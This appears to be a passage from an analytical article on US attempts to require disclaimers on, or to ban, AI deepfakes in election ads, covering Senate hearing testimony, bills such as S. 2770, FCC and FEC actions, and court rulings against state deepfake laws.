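Google had just announced that political advertisers must disclose synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events". Potter welcomed this but did not think companies should set the rules. Google's policy did not apply to Facebook or X, or apparently to unpaid videos on YouTube, which Google owned. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owned the AI developer DeepMind and could change the policy at any time.

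### The objections

Fischer asked Chilson whether disclaimers would make campaigning more expensive. "Absolutely," he said, and added that they would also crowd out the candidate's message and could make it harder for small campaigns to compete. The problem is worst online, where many ads are small or last only a few seconds. Chilson noted that the FEC took twelve years to adapt its existing disclaimers to internet ads, partly for this reason. Potter cited the same delay as evidence that the law could not keep up with technology.

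Fischer then asked Cohn whether an AI disclaimer would violate advertisers' First Amendment rights by compelling them to speak. Courts judge disclosure rules by exacting scrutiny, which is milder than the test for bans and requires the government to show that the rule is substantially related to a sufficiently important interest. Cohn wrote that in election cases the Supreme Court had accepted an interest in showing voters where money and ads came from, but not a general interest in giving them more information. He thought the use of AI was no more relevant to voters than the brand of camera used.

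He also expected the labels to defeat their own purpose. Like Chilson, he thought nearly every ad might need one, and "if everything has a disclosure, nothing has a disclosure". Voters would then view honest ads as skeptically as deceptive ones, which would increase the liar's dividend.

The camera comparison is convincing for color correction but much less so for a fake speech. A cloned voice can mislead voters about who is speaking, and preventing that is close to the interest the Court has already recognized. Cohn acknowledged to Fischer that a disclaimer might serve the government's interest if Congress drew it much more narrowly.

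### "Materially" or "in whole or in part"

The wording of Klobuchar's disclaimer bill, S. 1596, was easy to criticize. It covered any ad with an image or video footage "generated in whole or in part" with generative AI. Chilson saw no principled line between generative AI and older editing tools, so he feared every ad would need a label. But the bill's wording did not mention audio, so a cloned voice over ordinary footage, one of the most deceptive uses of AI, would not have required one.

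Potter's versions covered "electoral content" of any kind and depended on the word "materially". In his spoken testimony, he wanted a disclaimer when AI had "materially altered or falsified" the content. That would include a cloned voice but exclude most routine editing. The spoken wording was better than his written version, which also covered content "otherwise influenced" by AI and could bring back some of the problems Chilson described.

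It also resembled Google's policy, which exempted edits that did not affect an ad's claims. Chilson cited that policy approvingly as a private norm aimed at deception. Since Google was able to write a narrow labeling rule, Congress probably could too, though a federal law would face constitutional limits that a company's policy does not.

Klobuchar accepted part of the criticism. She told Cohn that Congress should be careful not to label every ad, which would make the label meaningless. In her closing remarks, she called the question of what disclaimers should cover the most "eye opening" part of the hearing. She did not want disclaimers to replace the power to take down outright fraud.

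Even a well-written disclaimer works only if people leave it in place, and they did not with the fake video of Biden announcing a military draft. Lindenbaum and Broussard doubted that a "rogue actor" would obey a labeling rule the way a candidate's campaign would. A label also may not undo the harm, since even fakes that people suspect can damage a politician.

### The FCC's attempt

In the summer of 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, proposed a rule that would have required television and radio stations to disclose, on air and in writing, when a political ad contained AI-generated content. The rule did not cover social media posts, so it would not have applied to the Vallas video.

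Before the FCC published the details of its plan, Cooksey (2024) warned the agency's chairwoman in a letter that parts of it fell within the FEC's exclusive jurisdiction and would "sow chaos among political campaigns". The Institute for Free Speech, a nonprofit that opposes many campaign finance rules, argued in its *Comments to the FCC on Proposed A.I. Rulemaking* (2024) that the FCC had no authority to require such disclosures. The FCC replied that it had jurisdiction and that its rule would complement the FEC's work.

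Three months after telling the FCC to stay out of the FEC's jurisdiction, Cooksey voted against an AI rule at the FEC, arguing that Congress had not authorized one. The two positions were legally compatible, but together they left no agency to require the labels. The FCC's plan was still a proposal in late November 2024, after the election.

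## Could Congress ban deceptive AI content in elections?

Potter's second remedy was a law against using AI for electoral fraud or manipulation. He wanted it to cover fakes that even a wider fraud rule would miss, including those meant to "disrupt the administration of elections". He was thinking partly of foreign governments, so he saw the law as a matter of national security as well as fair campaigning.

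Potter offered no statutory text. The closest thing to his ban before Congress was Klobuchar's S. 2770.

### What S. 2770 would have banned

As introduced, the bill would have made it illegal to knowingly distribute materially deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. It would have applied to everyone, not only campaigns and political committees, and would also have covered deceptive media in "Federal election activity", which here means public communications that promote or attack a federal candidate.

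Under the U.S. Senate bill, media counted as deceptive only if it met two conditions. First, AI must have altered or generated the material, and the result must appear authentic. Second, given its quality and where it appeared, a reasonable person would either get "a fundamentally different understanding or impression" than from the unaltered original, or believe that it accurately showed an appearance, speech or conduct that never happened. The bill did not define "materially" in the phrase "materially deceptive".

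Broadcasters could still show a deepfake in genuine news coverage if they made clear that its authenticity was in question. Newspapers, magazines and news sites could publish one if they clearly stated that it did not accurately represent the candidate. Satire and parody were exempt and needed no label.

The bill was narrower than Potter's proposal in one important way. It usually would not have covered a fake election official announcing the wrong voting date, because the official is not a federal candidate and the message need not mention one. It would have covered the 2024 robocall that imitated Biden's voice, but not the same message in a stranger's voice.

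### Who would enforce a ban

Potter suggested three ways to enforce his proposals. Congress could overhaul the FEC's enforcement process, which he called "often gridlocked and slow". It could create criminal penalties for the Justice Department to enforce. Or it could let candidates targeted by deceptive AI seek rapid relief in federal court.

S. 2770 relied mainly on the last of these. A candidate could ask a judge to stop the distribution of a fake, and courts would have to give such cases priority. The candidate could also sue for damages, and the winner might recover legal fees. But the candidate would have to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. Another clause made every violation "defamation per se", meaning a court would presume harm to the victim's reputation.

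Private lawsuits can go ahead even when the FEC cannot act, as in the 2026 midterm campaign. They are much less useful against an anonymous account or a foreign government. Cohn also worried that candidates would abuse them. Since no technology could reliably detect AI-made media, a candidate could sue over almost any edited video they disliked. Under the bill, a defendant who defeated an injunction request could not recover legal fees, so even weak lawsuits might scare off critics.

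### Potter's constitutional argument

Potter first argued that the First Amendment protects voters' interest in judging political messages and knowing who is really speaking. He said the government has a compelling interest in protecting elections, and nobody has a competing right to defraud voters. Klobuchar agreed that the First Amendment does not shield fraud, citing a recent 7–2 Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett.

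Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Potter about a hypothetical in which one of Senator Deb Fischer's opponents knowingly released a realistic fake of her saying something she had never said. Potter said that courts would recognize a compelling interest in regulating it. He said that a candidate may wrongly claim that an opponent supports or opposes abortion rights, because that is the candidate's own speech, but that with a deepfake "you are falsifying the speaker".

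Peter Welch of Vermont then asked how to define the line. Cohn had just described two misleading ads. In 2012, Mitt Romney's campaign cut lines from a Barack Obama speech so that Obama seemed to belittle business owners. In 2020, Biden's campaign cut about 19 sentences from a Trump speech so that Trump seemed to call COVID-19 a hoax. Potter drew the line at creating words a person had not said. He considered both ads permissible because the quotations were real, but he pointed out that a computer could use his voice from that afternoon to make him appear to call the hearing ridiculous and oppose any regulation.

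This line is fairly clear, but it doesn't separate harmful from harmless deception, because cutting 19 sentences from a speech can mislead voters as badly as inventing one.

Potter also told Klobuchar why he thought the usual remedy, more speech, would fail. He imagined a fake secret recording of a candidate making racist and misogynist comments. The candidate would have to persuade voters not to believe what they had seen for themselves. His argument is plausible, but in the Warren experiment the deepfake video deceived no more people than the same story in text.

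### Why Cohn thought the ban would fail

Cohn relied mainly on *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a man who lied about receiving a military medal. The Stolen Valor Act made such lies a crime. The government argued that the First Amendment did not protect false statements, but the Court disagreed and struck the law down.

The justices who voted to strike down the Stolen Valor Act disagreed on the test. Justice Anthony Kennedy's group applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan preferred a milder test because the law covered lies about easily verifiable facts. But both groups noted that valid laws against lying usually address a specific harm, such as the injury to a victim of fraud.

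Potter correctly said that nobody has a right to commit fraud, but Cohn argued that most political deepfakes are not legally fraud. Fraud requires a knowing and important falsehood, a victim who relied on it, and an actual injury. S. 2770 went beyond fraud because it required neither reliance nor injury, and beyond defamation because it did not require damage to a candidate's reputation.

Cohn thought voters, not the government, should judge the truth of claims about candidates, but that the government could punish lies about voting procedures. Such lies interfere with voting itself, and officials can easily check the facts. A federal court had allowed the prosecution of a man whose social media posts were meant to convince people that they could vote by text message. Courts had also allowed cases over robocalls telling people in Black neighborhoods that police and debt collectors would use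 mail-in voters' personal information. S. 2770 mostly left out lies about voting and concentrated on claims about candidates, the speech that is hardest to regulate.

Under strict scrutiny, the government would first have to show that the ban was necessary by identifying an actual problem and a direct causal link between the speech and the harm. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled against a Minnesota ban on knowingly false claims about ballot questions. The state had argued that common sense showed such lies could change an election, but the court called this conjecture. Potter faced a similar problem because he had admitted that AI's effect on any particular election was uncertain.

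The court would then ask whether the law covered too much. Cohn objected that S. 2770 treated a video sent to a relative like a national television ad. It applied at any time, not only shortly before an election, and it could ban messages that were true overall.

He also thought it covered too little, because the same deception was legal without AI. Foreign operatives would remain beyond the reach of American courts, and voters who thought deepfakes were illegal might be more likely to believe the ones those operatives made. Mark Warner answered the objection about singling out AI by saying that the law often treats the most dangerous version of a harm more severely, as it does with murder by terrorists or with chemical weapons. But that argument works only if AI fakes are more dangerous, which Cohn disputed.

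Finally, a court would ask whether true speech could solve the problem without a ban. Cohn thought it nearly always could in politics. He acknowledged a possible exception just before an election, when there may be no time to uncover and answer a lie. That suggests a law limited to the last days of a campaign would have a better chance of being upheld than S. 2770.

When Ossoff pressed him, Cohn agreed in principle that the government could regulate some knowing, realistic fabrications. On that point, the two witnesses were closer than their opening statements suggested. But Cohn did not see how to write a law "in a manner that will satisfy strict scrutiny".

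### A younger Biden and a flattering fake

Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, asked Chilson whether Biden's campaign could break such a law by using AI software to make Biden look younger in photographs. Chilson said it potentially could, and asked why the law should treat software differently from makeup and lighting.

Klobuchar answered that the bill was about materially deceptive ads, not cosmetic changes. She cited fake depictions of Trump hugging Fauci and of Elizabeth Warren saying Republicans should not be allowed to vote. Simon thought courts could use materiality to draw the line, as they would with a claim that breath mints cure cancer.

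Commercial advertising receives less constitutional protection than political speech, so the comparison with breath mints doesn't help much. Chilson wrote that the Federal Trade Commission's test for deceptive ads would be unconstitutional if applied to politics. Cohn told Fischer that a "reasonable person" standard was also hard to apply, since voters differ in what matters to them and how easily they recognize edited media.

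Hagerty's example also had some basis in the wording of the bill, which covered fakes that made people believe in "any appearance" the person had not actually exhibited. That could include a face without wrinkles. Klobuchar's reassurance therefore depended on the word "materially", which the bill did not define. A court would probably have read it her way, but a cautious campaign lawyer might not have wanted to risk it.

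Chilson's main objection to S. 2770 was that it could treat a truthful ad as deceptive if AI editing gave viewers a different impression from the original footage. He called the bill "an incumbent protection act" because it restricted cheap tools that help new candidates but not expensive hand editing. Potter told Welch that selectively edited quotations were permissible, but the bill could have banned them if the editor used AI.

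Chilson also gave Welch the harder case of an AI video that makes a politician look good by showing them saying something they never said, in a place they never visited. He thought it would be difficult to ban damaging fakes while allowing this one. Potter's line covers both, because the speech is invented in each. That is consistent with his concern for voters, whom a flattering lie can also mislead. But it weakens his comparison with fraud and defamation, because the politician has suffered no injury. In practice, a politician who liked the video would be unlikely to sue.

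Potter's line also needs an exception for speech the candidate has approved, and S. 2770 had no such exception. Chilson described software that translates a video and changes the speaker's mouth movements to match the new language. A candidate could use it to address Hindi speakers without knowing Hindi. The video would show speech that never took place, but it would convey the candidate's real message.

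### The vote in May 2024

By the spring of 2024, Klobuchar had three AI election bills ready for a committee vote: S. 2770, S. 3875 and S. 3897. S. 3875 was a new disclaimer bill with the Alaska Republican Lisa Murkowski. It covered ads "substantially generated" by AI, exempted minor alterations and set fines of up to $50,000 per ad, according to *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024). Under S. 3897, the federal Election Assistance Commission would write voluntary AI guidelines for election officials.

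Two days before the vote, Potter endorsed all three bills. In his letter for the Campaign Legal Center (2024), he said S. 2770 was narrowly tailored to ban "only the most pernicious uses of AI". He also cited a University of Maryland survey in which 84 percent of registered voters supported a ban on deepfakes in political ads, though public support does not make a ban constitutional.

The next day, six organizations sent the committee a letter against S. 2770. They included the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, so the opposition was not only conservative. The letter, published by TechFreedom (2024), described a 2022 primary ad in North Carolina in which a deepfake of the candidate Bo Hines said he was "a lot more liberal on certain social issues". Hines had said exactly that in a 2017 article, but the bill would still have banned the ad. The ad also tests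 the line Potter drew, because it showed a fake performance of real words.

On 15 May the committee approved the guidelines bill 11–0 and the other two 9–2. Accounts disagree about whether any Republicans supported S. 2770. The Tech Oversight Project (2024), an advocacy group, called the 9–2 votes bipartisan, and the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024) also said S. 2770 had Republican support. But Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reported that both votes followed party lines and that the official count left out absent Republicans who voted no by proxy. Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security* (2024) named Mitch McConnell and Ted Cruz among them. The party-line account is more convincing because the committee had nine Democrats, matching the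 nine votes in favor.

Fischer supported the guidelines but said the other two bills "miss the mark". She objected that they defined AI too vaguely and that states were better placed to regulate their own elections. *Senate committee passes three bills to safeguard elections from AI* (Feiner, 2024) reports her argument that S. 2770 would restrict unpaid political speech, which she said federal campaign finance law had never done in its 50 years. Potter had presented the ban as part of campaign finance law, but S. 2770 could apply to people who spent no money.

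The committee removed the defamation clause, which Chilson and Cohn had both criticized because defamation is a matter of state law. It left the definition of deceptive media almost unchanged. The full Senate never passed the bill, and Klobuchar did not get the law she had hoped for before the 2024 election.

Senators reintroduced the ban as S. 1213 in March 2025. By then Republicans controlled the Senate, and McConnell, who had opposed the earlier bill, chaired the Rules Committee. The Senate had not passed S. 1213 by April 2026.

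### What courts have said about state bans

States passed their own laws without waiting for Congress, which gave courts a chance to consider the arguments Potter and Cohn had made. California's AB 2839, which took effect in September 2024, banned knowingly distributing certain materially deceptive election content with malice. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, the ban applied for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterward.

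Christopher Kohls, who had made a satirical video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued the day the governor signed the law. The satirical site The Babylon Bee later joined him. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez ruled in their favor in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He acknowledged that deepfakes arguably posed significant risks to elections, but wrote that the problem "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat" (The Washington Times, 2025). He found that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker (Legal Insurrection, *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules*, 2025).

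This is a bad sign for S. 2770, because California's law was narrower in that it required malice and had a time limit. But California's law was also broader in that it let any viewer of the content sue, while the federal bill let only candidates sue. S. 2770 also exempted satire without requiring a label, so Kohls would have had a much easier defense under it.

Hawaii's law came even closer to the line Potter drew. According to Calvert's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), it covered media showing people "engaging in speech or conduct" that they had not engaged in. But it punished reckless distribution as well as deliberate deception. Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked the law in January 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that she considered it presumptively invalid because it discriminated by content and speaker.

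Montana's law required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Three candidates complained to the state after a political committee added pride flags and preferred pronouns to candidates' photographs in its flyers. In September 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Montana from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* explains that the judge accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found that the law was not narrowly tailored. The ruling was a setback for labeling requirements too, because the judge applied strict scrutiny rather than the milder test that courts normally use for disclosure.

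These judges mostly reasoned as Cohn had. The Montana judge accepted Potter's claim about the government's interest, but that was not enough to save the law. All three were trial judges, though, so their decisions do not bind courts elsewhere.

Minnesota's law has survived so far, but no court has found it constitutional. The law makes it a crime to knowingly share a deepfake within 90 days of an election with intent to harm a candidate or influence the result. Mary Franson, a state legislator, joined Kohls in challenging it. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block the law while the case continued, because Franson had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The same court decided *281 Care Committee*, so Minnesota may face that precedent when a judge considers the First Amendment directly.

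X, Elon Musk's social media company, also sued Minnesota, arguing that the state law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what users post. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported that a judge rejected that claim without deciding whether the law violated the First Amendment.

Section 230 did defeat a second California law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove deceptive election content. California appealed in September 2025, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by HLLI, the law firm representing Kohls. Cohn, by then at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, wrote a brief for the foundation and TechFreedom in support of the challengers (2026).

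Federal officials have also tried to override state AI laws more broadly. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But private plaintiffs brought the California, Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota cases.
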